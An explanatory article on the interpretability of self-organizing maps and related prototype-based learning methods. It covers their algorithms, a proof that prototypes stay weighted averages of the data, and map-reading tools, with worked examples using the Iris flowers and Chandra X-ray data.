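# Interpretability of self-organizing maps and other prototype-based learning models

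## What are a self-organizing map and a prototype?

A self-organizing map (SOM) is a method of data analysis that summarises a large set of measurements with a much smaller set of typical examples, arranged on a grid so that similar ones are near each other. Each typical example is called a *prototype* and is stored as a list of numbers that represents a group of data items. The Finnish computer scientist Teuvo Kohonen introduced the SOM in 1981–82, and analysts have since used it on patents, viral DNA, company finances and factory processes. It is probably the best-known of the prototype-based methods, some of which are used to explore data and others to classify it.

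These methods have a reputation for being interpretable. A prototype lists the same measurements as the data, in the same order and units, so anyone who can read a data item can read a prototype. In *Prototype-based models in machine learning*, Biehl, Hammer and Villmann (2016) count this among the main advantages of prototype classifiers, because an expert in the subject can discuss a prototype like any other observation. They contrast this with feed-forward neural networks, which lack this advantage. However, the argument only concerns the format of prototypes, and leaves open how the model uses them and whether reading them helps anyone.

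### From a flower to a vector

The *Iris* dataset in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) repository, for example, contains measurements of 150 irises that the statistician Ronald Fisher used in 1936. There are fifty flowers from each of three species, and each flower has four *features*: sepal length, sepal width, petal length and petal width, all in centimetres. A flower's four values, written in a fixed order, form a *vector*, such as (5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2). A value's position identifies its feature, so 1.4, in third place, is the petal length. The vector can also be pictured as a point in the *input space*, which has one axis for each feature.

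| | Sepal length | Sepal width | Petal length | Petal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower 1 (setosa) | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Flower 51 (versicolor) | 7.0 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Flower 102 (virginica) | 5.8 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Prototype A (stands for 50 flowers) | 5.01 | 3.43 | 1.46 | 0.25 |
| Prototype B (stands for 62 flowers) | 5.90 | 2.75 | 4.39 | 1.43 |
| Prototype C (stands for 38 flowers) | 6.85 | 3.07 | 5.74 | 2.07 |

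The lower three rows are prototypes that a standard algorithm, k-means, computed from all 150 flowers without using the species names. Prototype A is the average of fifty flowers and matches none of them exactly, but it can still be read as a small iris with short, very narrow petals.

Most data need more processing before they look like this table. *Essentials of the self-organizing map* (Kohonen, 2013) describes a map of 4,000 Reuters news articles, each represented as a vector of 1,960 weighted word counts. Photographs are harder to prepare because nearly every pixel changes when the same object moves a little to the left or the light changes. Kohonen therefore recommends extracting features that stay stable under such changes instead of comparing raw pixels. Someone has to choose these features before the map can learn any prototypes.

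### Distance and quantization error

To say which prototype stands for which flower, one needs a *distance*. The usual choice is the Euclidean distance, the straight line between two points. For an item $x$ and a prototype $w$ with $n$ features each, it is

$$d(x,w)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-w_j)^2}.$$

Flower 1 lies 0.14 cm from prototype A, 3.42 cm from B and 5.06 cm from C, so A is its *closest prototype*. Flower 51 is almost as close to C (1.25 cm) as it is to B (1.23 cm). The formula adds up squared differences without adjusting for units or scale. If Fisher's table gave petal width in millimetres and the rest in centimetres, the squared difference in petal width would count a hundred times as much. Kohonen's remedy for features on different scales is to rescale them all to the same variance, or the same range, before computing any distance.

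*Vector quantization* means representing many items by a few prototypes, each item by its closest one. The full iris table holds 600 measurements. Three prototypes hold twelve, and a letter per flower records which prototype stands for it. What this shorthand loses is the *quantization error*, the average distance between the items and their closest prototypes:

$$QE=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{\mu=1}^{P} d\big(x^{\mu},\,w^{*}(x^{\mu})\big),$$

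where $P$ is the number of items, $x^{\mu}$ is item number $\mu$, and $w^{*}(x^{\mu})$ is the prototype closest to it.

Biehl and colleagues define the error as half the sum of the squared distances, while Kohonen uses the mean of the squared distances. For the three iris prototypes, the squared distances add up to 78.9, so the error is 39.4 by the first definition and 0.53 by the second. The average distance itself is at most the square root of 0.53, about 0.73 cm. Published errors can be compared directly only if they were calculated with the same formula.

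A single prototype at the average of all the flowers would give a total error of about 680, so the three prototypes' total of 78.9 is about 88% lower. But adding prototypes generally lowers the error whether or not the data contain groups, and the error falls to zero with one prototype per flower. Biehl and colleagues therefore accept it as a measure of quality only when comparing models with the same number of prototypes. They also caution against equating vector quantization with discovering clusters, because it works well even on data that have none.

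### The family, from k-means to LVQ

The simplest way to find good prototypes is *k-means*. It assigns every item to its closest prototype, moves each prototype to the average of its assigned items, and repeats until nothing changes. Poor starting positions can spoil the result. R Documentation's *kmeans*, a manual page for the statistics language R, notes that a starting prototype may have no items assigned to it, and repeats the common advice to try several random starts.

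In *neural gas*, each item moves many prototypes toward itself at once, the closest one most, the second closest less, and so on. This makes the result depend less on where the prototypes started. The *self-organizing map* (SOM) attaches the prototypes to a fixed grid, usually two-dimensional, and moves those near each other on the grid together, so neighbours end up alike and the grid can serve as a picture of the data. A grid position together with its prototype is a *unit*, and the unit whose prototype is closest to a given item is that item's *best-matching unit*. *Learning vector quantization* (LVQ), also Kohonen's, gives every prototype a class label, uses the labels of the training items to position the prototypes, and assigns a new item the label of its closest prototype. The methods are presented here from simple to elaborate, not by date. Thomas Martinetz and Klaus Schulten introduced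 neural gas in 1991, modelling it on the SOM.

Prototype-based methods differ mainly in whether they learn from labels. *Unsupervised learning* uses the items alone and looks for a compact or orderly description of them, as k-means, neural gas and the SOM do. *Supervised learning* uses items paired with the right answers and looks for a rule that will give the right answer for new items, as LVQ does. In the iris example, the k-means prototypes only partly match the species. Prototype A represents all fifty setosa flowers and no others, but B represents 48 versicolor and 14 virginica, one of which is flower 102. This mixture is not an error by the k-means criterion, which ignores species, so an analyst who wants prototypes of species has to supply the species labels.

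Among supervised models, people most often contrast prototypes with the layered neural network, which passes an input vector through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to them. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the right answer and works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Training then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, over many examples. This procedure does not require the weights to resemble an input.

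### Brain maps and signal codes

Kohonen's map grew out of two earlier lines of work, one of which was the study of the brain. From the late 1950s, physiologists found single nerve cells that respond to specific stimuli. They also found that such cells are often arranged so that a cell's position in the tissue corresponds to the value of some feature. In the hearing areas, for instance, neighbouring cells prefer similar pitches. In the 1970s, Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw and others built models in which this kind of order arises through learning or growth. Kohonen recalls that the early learning models produced maps in small patches with random jumps between them, and did not scale up to large networks or to inputs with many features.

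The other ancestor is signal coding. Stuart Lloyd worked out the basic idea of quantization for single numbers in 1957, and Edward Forgy extended it to vectors in 1965. Engineers used it to save bandwidth. The sender and receiver keep the same list of prototypes, called a "codebook", and the sender transmits only the number of the closest entry. The order of the entries doesn't matter for this purpose, but Kohonen added a global order over the grid.

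Honkela, who later worked with Kohonen, lists several technical reports on the idea from 1981, including one about arranging speech sounds by similarity. People usually cite Kohonen (1982), *Self-Organized Formation of Topologically Correct Feature Maps*, which simulated a rectangular array of units that all received the same input vectors of three numbers. At each step, the program picked the unit with the strongest response and turned its stored vector, along with those of its eight nearest neighbours, slightly towards the input. The stored vectors started out random, but by the end their distribution resembled that of the inputs, and neighbouring units held similar vectors. This version measured response by an inner product (the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries), while later ones use distance. Both rules pick the same unit in this simulation because all the vectors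 had length one.

Another simulation in the paper, which resembled hearing more closely, sent signals of random frequency through a bank of filters to ten units in a row. After 2,000 steps, the frequency to which each unit responded most strongly rose steadily from 0.55 at the first unit to 0.98 at the ninth, but the tenth was out of order at 0.83. Kohonen remarked that natural maps in the auditory cortex show a similar amount of disorder.

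The method spread far beyond neuroscience. Kohonen and colleagues had counted 7,768 publications on the SOM by the end of 2005, and the number had passed 10,000 by his 2013 article. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Self-Organizing Maps* (Guérin, Chauvet and Saubion, 2025) lists recent applications to debt crises, sentiment in text and patrol routes for indoor drones. *An eco-driving approach for ride comfort improvement* (2025) applies the map to driving data, and *Novel sparse matrix algorithm expands the feasible size of a self-organizing map* (2025) applies it to Medline, a database that indexes more than 30 million medical articles.

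### What "interpretable" can mean

Researchers have never agreed on what makes a model interpretable. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) found that papers used the word for several distinct ideas, often without defining it, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the term ill-defined. For prototype models, it helps to ask three separate questions, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

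Lipton discusses a notion of transparency in which every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and he observes that this requires inputs that people can understand one by one. The iris measurements meet this requirement, but the inputs to Kohonen's map of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* do not. Each document began as a vector of 39,058 weighted word counts, which his group multiplied by a fixed random matrix to shorten it to 1,000 numbers and save computing time. The prototypes have the same format as these shortened vectors, so every number in them is a random mixture of word counts. People who browse the map read keywords and article titles instead. A model can also be too large for a person to read. Kohonen's largest map, of nearly seven million patent abstracts, has 1,002,240 prototypes of 500 numbers each, or about half a billion numbers. Lipton likewise argues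 that linear models and decision trees can grow so large that a compact neural network is more transparent.

The *faithfulness* of an explanation is the degree to which it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but wrong explanation of how the model reached it. This may be worse than any other combination of plausibility and faithfulness. Models that compare items with stored examples have an advantage in faithfulness because they can follow a clear decision procedure. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a model that finds the stored item most similar to the new one and copies its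 class. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want a test, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim like any other. They cite attention mechanisms, components of language models that some researchers had described that way before later work cast doubt on it. In a prototype model, the distance is the obvious thing to check, because someone who compares flower 102 with prototype B by eye may weight petals and sepals quite differently from the formula.

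We can only find out whether a reading helps people by testing it with people doing a task, and their success is weak evidence that the reading is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, but they would know nothing about how the model works.

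## Why do the stored prototypes have the same format as the inputs?

Training a self-organizing map changes a prototype only by mixing it with data. A mixture of heights is still a height, so an entry that starts in centimetres stays in centimetres.

The programmer sets part of the format before training. *torchsom* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for SOMs in which every unit's stored vector has as many numbers as an input. Equal length alone doesn't make the vector meaningful, since four arbitrary numbers can match the length of an iris measurement without describing a flower. The numbers gain meaning from the way training changes them.

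### The stepwise algorithm

Kohonen's original algorithm handles one data item at a time. Every unit first needs a starting prototype, for instance a randomly chosen data item. The program then repeats these steps:

1. Present an input, picked at random or in rotation.
2. Compute its distance to every prototype and find the best-matching unit.
3. Move that unit's prototype part of the way towards the input, and move the prototypes of its grid neighbours a smaller part of the way.
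4. Shrink the neighbourhood and the step size slightly.

In symbols, the third step is

$$m \leftarrow m + h\,(x-m).$$

Kohonen writes $m$, for "model", instead of the $w$ used in the distance formula above. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old prototype. The difference $x-m$, computed entry by entry, is the vector from the prototype to the input, and $h$ is the fraction of that vector by which the prototype moves. The prototype doesn't move if $h=0$ and equals the input if $h=1$.

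The *neighbourhood function* sets this fraction for each unit. The usual choice has the bell shape of a Gaussian curve:

$$h_{ci}(t)=\alpha(t)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert r_c-r_i\rVert^2}{2\,\sigma(t)^2}\right).$$

Here $c$ is the best-matching unit, $i$ is the unit to move, $r_c$ and $r_i$ are their positions on the grid, and $t$ counts the steps. The step size $\alpha$, also known as the learning rate, is the fraction for the best-matching unit, and the width $\sigma$ controls how quickly the fraction falls off around it. Because the formula uses distance on the grid, two neighbouring units move together even when their prototypes are still very different.

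Kohonen advises starting $\sigma$ at about half the diameter of the grid and reducing it to a fraction of that over about 1,000 steps. The map develops its rough order during these steps, and fine adjustment then takes about ten times as many. $\sigma$ should never reach zero, because then only the best-matching unit would move and nothing would keep neighbouring units alike. Kohonen suggests keeping it above half the spacing between units.

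Shrinking the step size seems to matter less than shrinking the neighbourhood. *Cognitive Modelling Aspects of Neurodevelopmental Disorders Using Standard and Oscillating Neighbourhood SOM* (2025) obtained reasonable maps with a constant step size, as long as it was not too large, but found that a shrinking neighbourhood was essential. In *Explainable Self-Organizing Artificial Intelligence Captures Landscape Changes Correlated with Human Impact Data*, Wandeto and Dresp-Langley (2024) kept both the step size and the neighbourhood constant while training a 4 × 4 map on satellite images of Las Vegas, but they used the map only for its quantization error, which does not depend on whether the grid is in order.

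### One step with numbers

Suppose three units in a row each store a height and a weight. The input is one person's measurements, 170 cm and 70 kg. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\sigma\approx0.85$ grid steps, $h$ is 0.5 for the best-matching unit and 0.25 for its immediate neighbours.

| Unit | Prototype before | Distance to input | $h$ | Move | Prototype after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (150 cm, 50 kg) | 28.3 | 0.25 | +5 cm, +5 kg | (155 cm, 55 kg) |
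| Second | (165 cm, 65 kg) | 7.1 | 0.5 | +2.5 cm, +2.5 kg | (167.5 cm, 67.5 kg) |
| Third | (180 cm, 80 kg) | 14.1 | 0.25 | −2.5 cm, −2.5 kg | (177.5 cm, 77.5 kg) |

The new height of each unit depends on its old height, the height of the input and $h$. Weights affect heights only by helping to determine which unit is closest. The first entry therefore remains a height in centimetres after the step.

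The three prototypes have also moved closer together, which is the smoothing effect of the neighbourhood. Late in training, the same input would move the prototypes much less. With $\alpha=0.05$, $\sigma=0.5$ and the same starting prototypes, it would move the second unit by 0.25 cm and the first by about 0.14 cm.

### Every prototype is a weighted average

The update can be rearranged:

$$m+h(x-m)=(1-h)\,m+h\,x.$$

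So the new prototype is a blend of the old prototype and the input. If $h$ lies between 0 and 1, neither share is negative and the two add up to 1, so the blend is a weighted average. The Gaussian function keeps $h$ in this range whenever the step size is between 0 and 1. *Self-Organizing Maps with Optimized Latent Positions* (Ubukata, Notsu and Honda, 2026) specifies that range of step sizes for the standard algorithm.

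It remains to show that a prototype is still an average of *data* after thousands of steps. Suppose that at some point it is one, so that

$$m=\sum_{i=1}^{P}a_i x_i,\qquad a_i\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{P}a_i=1,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_P$ are the data items. If the next input is item $k$, the updated prototype is

$$(1-h)\,m+h\,x_k=\sum_{i=1}^{P}(1-h)\,a_i x_i+h\,x_k.$$

The update multiplies every old coefficient by $1-h$ and then adds $h$ to the coefficient of item $k$. The new coefficients are nonnegative and sum to $(1-h)+h=1$, so the new prototype is also a weighted average of the data. A prototype that starts as a data item has a coefficient of 1 for that item and 0 for all the others, so it is a weighted average at the start and remains one after every step.

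Suppose the three starting prototypes were the measurements of real people and the next input is (152 cm, 60 kg). The first unit is now the closest, and with the same $h$ it moves to (153.5 cm, 57.5 kg). This is a weighted average of the person it started from (37.5%), the person in the previous step (12.5%) and the newest person (50%).

*How Many Dissimilarity/Kernel Self Organizing Map Variants Do We Need?* (Rossi, 2014) reviews methods that use this result to store the coefficients instead of the prototypes. These methods compute all the distances they need from the coefficients and a table of distances between data items. According to *On-line relational SOM for dissimilarity data* (2012), the stepwise version of this method is equivalent to the ordinary stepwise algorithm if the table holds Euclidean distances and the data span the input space.

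The condition on the starting prototypes is easy to meet, but programs often don't meet it. Wandeto and Dresp-Langley met it by starting their sixteen units, each holding a red, a green and a blue value, from pixels of the training image. Ubukata and colleagues spread the starting prototypes over a flat sheet through the mean of the data, along the two directions in which the data vary most. The sheet extends two standard deviations each way along both directions, so its corners can lie outside the data. A prototype's value for a feature that is never negative, such as a word count, could then start below zero.

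The starting prototype matters less as training goes on. Each update multiplies its share by $1-h$, so after twenty updates with $h=0.2$ it makes up only about 1.2% of the current prototype. The rest is a weighted average of data.

### The batch formula

For practical work Kohonen recommends a different algorithm, which uses all the data at once. Its formula follows from asking what a finished map would look like. Suppose the prototypes have settled. Individual inputs still pull on prototype $m_i$, but over the whole dataset the pulls must cancel:

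$$\sum_{t}h_{c(t)\,i}\,\big(x(t)-m_i\big)=0,$$

where $c(t)$ is the best-matching unit of input $x(t)$. Solving for $m_i$ gives

$$m_i=\frac{\sum_t h_{c(t)\,i}\,x(t)}{\sum_t h_{c(t)\,i}}.$$

The step size cancels from the top and bottom of the fraction, so the batch algorithm has no learning rate to choose. The equation does not give the prototypes directly, because the best-matching units in it depend on them. The program therefore assigns every item to its best-matching unit, uses the formula to replace all the prototypes at once, and repeats, usually for between a few and a few dozen cycles. If $h$ is 1 for the best-matching unit and 0 for all others, this is k-means.

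The formula directly gives each prototype as a weighted average of the data items. The coefficient of item $t$ is its $h$ divided by the sum of all the $h$ values, so the coefficients are never negative and add up to 1. The starting prototypes no longer need to be averages of data, because they affect only the first assignment of items to units. The result also does not depend on convergence, since every prototype is an average of data after every cycle.

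This example uses the three original units again, a dataset of four people, and a width of 0.85 grid steps. The table shows how much each person contributes to each new prototype.

| Person | Best-matching unit | Share in first | Share in second | Share in third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (152 cm, 54 kg) | First | 48% | 17% | 3% |
| (166 cm, 60 kg) | Second | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| (170 cm, 70 kg) | Second | 24% | 33% | 24% |
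| (182 cm, 86 kg) | Third | 3% | 17% | 48% |
| **New prototype** | | (160.7 cm, 60.3 kg) | (167.7 cm, 66.7 kg) | (174.3 cm, 74.8 kg) |

Only one person belongs to the first unit, and she accounts for less than half of its prototype, with the rest coming from people in other units. A prototype may therefore be a poor summary of the items assigned to it, especially if training stopped with a wide neighbourhood. The averaging also pulls the prototypes toward the middle of the data, so their heights run from about 161 to 174 cm, while the people's heights run from 152 to 182 cm.

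*Novel sparse matrix algorithm expands the feasible size of a self-organizing map* applies the batch algorithm to 33,375,866 Medline articles and a grid of 350 by 350 units. Each article is represented by 29,917 zeros and ones, which record whether the article carries each of the database's subject headings. Each prototype is a weighted average of these lists, so its values are proportions. If a prototype has 0.3 in the position for asthma, then 30% of the articles averaged into it, counted by neighbourhood weight, carry that heading. Each position means the same as it does in the data, but the values are fractions, which no article has.

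Kohonen says the batch algorithm is about ten times faster than the stepwise one. Berthier and colleagues timed another library, MiniSom, on 16,000 artificial items with 300 features. Training took 900 seconds item by item and 276 seconds with the batch routine, though some of that gain came from faster compiled code. The batch map was also better ordered. Its *topographic error*, the share of items whose two closest prototypes belong to units that are not neighbours, was 31%, compared with 76% for the stepwise map.

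An earlier comparison in *On-line relational SOM for dissimilarity data* had the opposite result. The batch version settled within 20 cycles on a poorly organised map, while the stepwise version was almost perfectly organised after 2,500 steps. Rossi points out that this comparison used random starting prototypes, and that the batch algorithm does much better when the prototypes start on a sheet through the data. The MiniSom runs started that way, which may explain the difference. In either case, the choice of algorithm affects the quality of the map but not the format of the prototypes.

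### What an average preserves

A weighted average can't be larger than the largest value that goes into it or smaller than the smallest. In a map trained on people between 150 and 190 cm tall, no prototype will be 210 cm tall. Prototypes also keep the inputs' units of measurement, and they obey any rule that every input obeys if the rule involves only sums and fixed multiples. For example, if the percentages in every input add up to 100, so do the percentages in every prototype. If every flower's petals are longer than they are wide, so are the petals of every prototype.

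Rescaling the features before training does not make the prototypes less interpretable, because the analyst can reverse it afterwards. Converting a prototype back to centimetres and kilograms gives the average of the original measurements with exactly the same weights. Kohonen's encyclopaedia map uses shortened vectors that are random mixtures of word counts. Someone who kept the original counts could still, in principle, compute readable counterparts of its prototypes by averaging those counts with the coefficients from the batch formula.

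Averaging does not preserve rules that involve multiplication. For example, two rectangles with width, height and area (2, 8, 16) and (8, 2, 16) have an average of (5, 5, 16), but a 5 by 5 rectangle has an area of 25. Each number in the average is within the observed range, yet no such rectangle can exist. More generally, the proof does not imply that an average resembles any real item. In the Las Vegas images, vegetation is red and water is black, so a prototype halfway between them would be a dark red that might not occur anywhere in the picture.

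### The design choices behind the result

The proof depends on how the map compares and moves prototypes, and changing either can break it or make it useless to a reader.

Inputs and prototypes have to be compared in input space. Berthier and colleagues offer four ways of measuring distance, and the proof holds for all of them because the choice only affects which unit is closest. The update still subtracts one list of measurements from another. Some maps measure similarity by an inner product instead, and Kohonen then rescales every prototype to the same length after each cycle. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which becomes roughly (0.71, 0.71) when rescaled to length 1. Rescaling preserves the ratio between the entries, but the entries are no longer averages.

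In *kernel* maps, a similarity function implicitly places the items in another space, often one with far more dimensions. Rossi explains that the prototypes of these maps are also combinations of data with coefficients that add up to 1. But they combine the items as represented in the other space, so they have no meaningful coordinates, and an analyst can't inspect them feature by feature. A weighted average is therefore readable only if it averages the measurements themselves.

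The same problem arises when a neural network layer transforms the data before it reaches the map. In *Self-Supervised Clustering on Image-Subtracted Data with Deep-Embedded Self-Organizing Map* (2022), each prototype still moves towards the input, but in *latent space*, the space of internal activations that a network computes from its inputs. The prototype is therefore a mixture of activations. Whether anyone can interpret it depends on what the activations mean, and the way layered networks store what they learn usually leaves this unclear.

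Finally, updates must only move prototypes toward the input. Some neighbourhood functions, the best known being the "Mexican hat", are positive near the best-matching unit and negative farther away, so distant units move away from the input. Suppose a distant unit holds (180 cm, 80 kg), the input is (150 cm, 50 kg) and $h$ is −0.1. The unit moves to (183 cm, 83 kg). After twenty updates with the same input and nothing pulling it back, it would be at about 352 cm and 252 kg. A step size above 1 is also a problem, because the prototype overshoots the input and its old value gets a negative weight.

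In *Navigating AGN variability with self-organizing maps*, Maruccia, De Cicco and colleagues (2025) tried the Mexican hat function on 20,647 objects from a telescope survey, to separate stars, ordinary galaxies and galaxies with an active core. They trained maps of many sizes for between 100 and 2,000 passes through the data. The topographic error was almost always close to 1, which means that an object's two closest prototypes were hardly ever neighbours on the grid, so they chose the Gaussian function instead. This result is about the order of the map rather than the range of its prototypes, but it is another reason to avoid repulsion in a map that people need to read. Learning vector quantization uses repulsion to keep classes apart, so its prototypes are not guaranteed to stay within the range of the inputs.

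### Data that have no average

Some data can't be added up. There is no halfway point between two words, or between two strands of DNA of different lengths. But we can still measure how different they are, for example by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other.

For such data, Kohonen replaces the mean in the batch algorithm with the *generalized median*, the item with the smallest total distance to the others in its group. In the group *cat*, *cart*, *card* and *care*, the total distances are 5, 3, 4 and 4, so *cart* becomes the prototype. Kohonen and others have built such maps for protein sequences and the DNA of viruses. *Fast Algorithm and Implementation of Dissimilarity Self-Organizing Maps* (2007) uses one to organise a list of words.

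The prototypes of a median map are always real items, which averaging does not guarantee, but they fit the data somewhat less well. In *Median topographic maps for biomedical data sets* (2009), a test on the iris data with six prototypes gave a quantization error of 44.85 when the prototypes had to be actual flowers and 40.96 when they could be anywhere. The test used neural gas, which has no grid, so it isolates the effect of the restriction.

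Median prototypes have further drawbacks on a grid. Two units can end up with the same item as their prototype. Units also can't sit in the gaps between groups of data, as they can in an ordinary map, so the gaps are harder to see. Rossi therefore prefers the variant that stores coefficients, and the only possible advantage he sees in median maps is that each cycle takes less computation. His preference makes sense for someone who wants a well-organised map, but a biologist can look up a median protein by name and can't do that with a list of coefficients.

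## How is a trained map read?

A finished map is a table of numbers with one row per unit, and reading it mostly means drawing that table in different ways. To show this, Biehl and colleagues trained a 4 by 6 grid of units on the 150 flowers in the iris data, without using the species names. Each of the 24 units has a prototype of four measurements, so the table has 96 numbers.

### One prototype and four component planes

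A *component plane* is a picture of the grid coloured by the value of one feature in each prototype. The iris map has four, one for each measurement. A reader can recover a single prototype by looking up the colour at its grid position in all four planes. The table compares the ends of the colour scales with the range of the flowers' measurements.

| Feature | Prototypes (cm) | Flowers (cm) |
|---|---|---|
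| Sepal length | 4.81 to 6.91 | 4.3 to 7.9 |
| Sepal width | 2.58 to 3.70 | 2.0 to 4.4 |
| Petal length | 1.59 to 5.70 | 1.0 to 6.9 |
| Petal width | 0.27 to 2.09 | 0.1 to 2.5 |

As weighted averages, the prototypes cover a narrower range than the flowers.

Someone who knows irises can already recognise some of these prototypes. The unit with the shortest petals has a petal length of 1.59 cm. In the data, setosa petals are 1.0 to 1.9 cm long, and those of the other species are at least 3.0 cm. If the prototype is a weighted average of flowers, at least 70% of the weight must come from setosa, since a larger share of the other species would push the average above 1.59 cm. At the other end of the range, a prototype with petals of 5.70 cm must include some virginica, because the longest versicolor petal is 5.1 cm.

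Component planes also show which features vary together, which none of the other views does. Petal length and petal width are strongly correlated in irises, so their planes have nearly the same pattern. The plane for sepal width has a different pattern because setosa flowers tend to combine short petals with wide sepals.

The same kind of picture works on much larger maps. Scaudo, D'Abrusco and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organizing Maps for the Exploration and Classification of X-Ray Sources*, trained a map of 1,600 units on 36,904 detections by the Chandra space telescope. Eleven features described each detection's X-ray spectrum and how much its brightness varied. The researchers coloured the units by the minimum, median and maximum value among the detections assigned to each unit, instead of by the prototype's value. This shows the spread within a unit, which a prototype hides. For example,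 a few isolated units had very high maximum variability, which the researchers traced to single outliers.

They also coloured the map by quantities left out of the training, such as the length of each observation. The longest observations were in the lower left corner, along with many of the most variable detections. A longer observation gives a source more time to change, so part of this pattern may come from how astronomers used the telescope. The planes of the eleven training features could not have shown this, because observation length was not one of those features.

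### The U-matrix

The *U-matrix* colours each unit by the average distance between its prototype and those of its neighbours on the grid:

$$U(i)=\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{k\in N_i} d(w_i,w_k),$$

where $N_i$ is the set of units next to unit $i$. High values mark places where the prototypes change abruptly from one unit to the next, and these are often borders between groups.

Suppose the three k-means prototypes A, B and C were units in a row. A is 3.35 cm from B, and B is 1.80 cm from C. The U-matrix would have 3.35 for A, 2.58 for B and 1.80 for C. The high value at A reflects the gap between setosa and the other two species. B's value is the average of a wide gap on one side and a narrower one on the other, so one has to look at the neighbouring values too to see which side the border is on.

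On the 24-unit map, the U-matrix suggests two groups: setosa, and a larger group containing both versicolor and virginica. An analyst could find this border without species labels. The U-matrix is more reliable for this than comparing the four component planes by eye, because it combines all four features using the same distance that the map uses to assign flowers. But it doesn't show which features make neighbouring units different, so the analyst needs the component planes to see that setosa has small petals. It also does little to separate versicolor from virginica, whose measurements overlap.

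### Counts and labels

The *hit count* of a unit is the number of items for which it is the best-matching unit. With 150 flowers and 24 units, the average hit count is 6.25. Three of the iris units have no flowers and lie between setosa and the other species. They still have four measurements each, so they look like any other unit in the component planes.

Hit counts show how much data each prototype represents, but they also partly depend on the shape of the grid. On the Chandra map, units on the edges had about 41 detections on average, compared with 21 for the other units. Scaudo and colleagues suspect that edge units, which have fewer neighbours, represent a larger part of the input space. If so, a bright rim on a plot of hit counts does not mean that the catalogue is full of unusual sources.

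*Labelling* adds information from outside the map. After training, Biehl and colleagues labelled each unit with the most common species among its flowers. They labelled five units setosa, ten versicolor and six virginica, and left the three empty units blank. The labels show a border between versicolor and virginica that was unclear in the U-matrix. They also show that a species' area on the map is a poor guide to how many flowers it has, since each species has fifty flowers but versicolor takes up twice as many units as setosa. If all the setosa flowers fall in setosa units, those five units hold ten flowers each on average, and the other sixteen occupied units hold about six.

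A majority label hides how mixed a unit is, so Scaudo and colleagues also printed the share of the dominant class in each unit. They took their labels from SIMBAD, a database of astronomical objects, which had an entry for about two thirds of the detections. With fifteen detailed classes, "star" was the dominant label in many units in the lower right of the map. When they merged the classes into four broad ones, many of these units changed to "young star", although the prototypes and assignments stayed the same. Ordinary stars had made up less than half of the labelled detections there, and the different types of young star outnumbered them once combined into one class.

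Labels can also suggest what an unidentified item is. SIMBAD listed 427 of the detections only as "part of a galaxy". Most of them fell on the map between units dominated by active galactic nuclei, the bright centres of some galaxies, and units dominated by young stars. Their positions in the sky showed that 76% of them came from three bright knots in a jet from the galaxy M87. An active nucleus produces that jet, so the map had narrowed down the possibilities, but the sky positions were needed to identify the source.

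Scaudo and colleagues also tested how well labels transfer to new detections. They retrained the map without the test data and gave each test detection the leading class around its best-matching unit, or no class if the lead was too small. The method labelled 1,446 of 2,700 detections, and 74% of those labels were correct. It did much worse on ordinary stars, getting 55 of 114 right.

### Why is this flower here?

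These views describe units, but a reader may also want to know why a particular item belongs to one unit and not another. Prototypes alone don't explain this, because a typical example doesn't show which of its features made it typical (Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues, 2019, *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*).

For any two prototypes, however, there is an exact answer. An item $x$ goes to prototype $b$ rather than $c$ if its squared distance to $b$ is smaller. The difference between the two squared distances is

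$$d^2(x,c)-d^2(x,b)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[(x_j-c_j)^2-(x_j-b_j)^2\Big].$$

Each feature has one term. A positive term means the item is closer to $b$ on that feature, and a negative term means closer to $c$. The terms add up exactly to the difference.

For example, flowers 51 and 102 belong to different species, but both are closer to k-means prototype B (mostly versicolor) than to C (mostly virginica). The table shows the terms for each flower, calculated from the rounded prototypes.

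| Feature | Flower 51 (versicolor) | Flower 102 (virginica) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | −1.19 | +1.09 |
| Sepal width | −0.19 | +0.13 |
| Petal length | +0.99 | −0.09 |
| Petal width | +0.45 | −0.19 |
| **Total** | **+0.06** | **+0.94** |

Flowers 51 and 102 both go to prototype B, but for opposite reasons. Flower 51 has long sepals, like the flowers around C, and only its petals put it with B. Flower 102 has petals slightly closer to those of C, as expected for a virginica, but its sepals are short, and sepal length alone contributes more than the net total. A botanist who thinks petals are the better guide to species could object that sepal length decided this assignment.

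The total also shows how close the decision was. For flower 51, terms of +1.44 and −1.38 nearly cancel out. To see how little it would take to change the result, we can rewrite each term as

$$2\,(b_j-c_j)\left(x_j-\frac{b_j+c_j}{2}\right).$$

So a feature matters most when the prototypes differ a lot on it and the item is far from the halfway point between them. The formula is linear in $x_j$, so each extra centimetre of sepal length changes the total by the same amount, here −1.9. A sepal 0.03 cm longer would bring flower 51 to a tie. The measurements are only accurate to 0.1 cm, so rounding could have changed its assignment.

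If an analyst rescaled the features before training, the terms have to use the rescaled values, because those are what the map compared. The calculation also works for some unreadable prototypes, such as the random mixtures of word counts in Kohonen's encyclopaedia map. The difference is linear in the mixtures, and the mixtures are linear in the original counts, so an analyst could still work out how much each word contributed.

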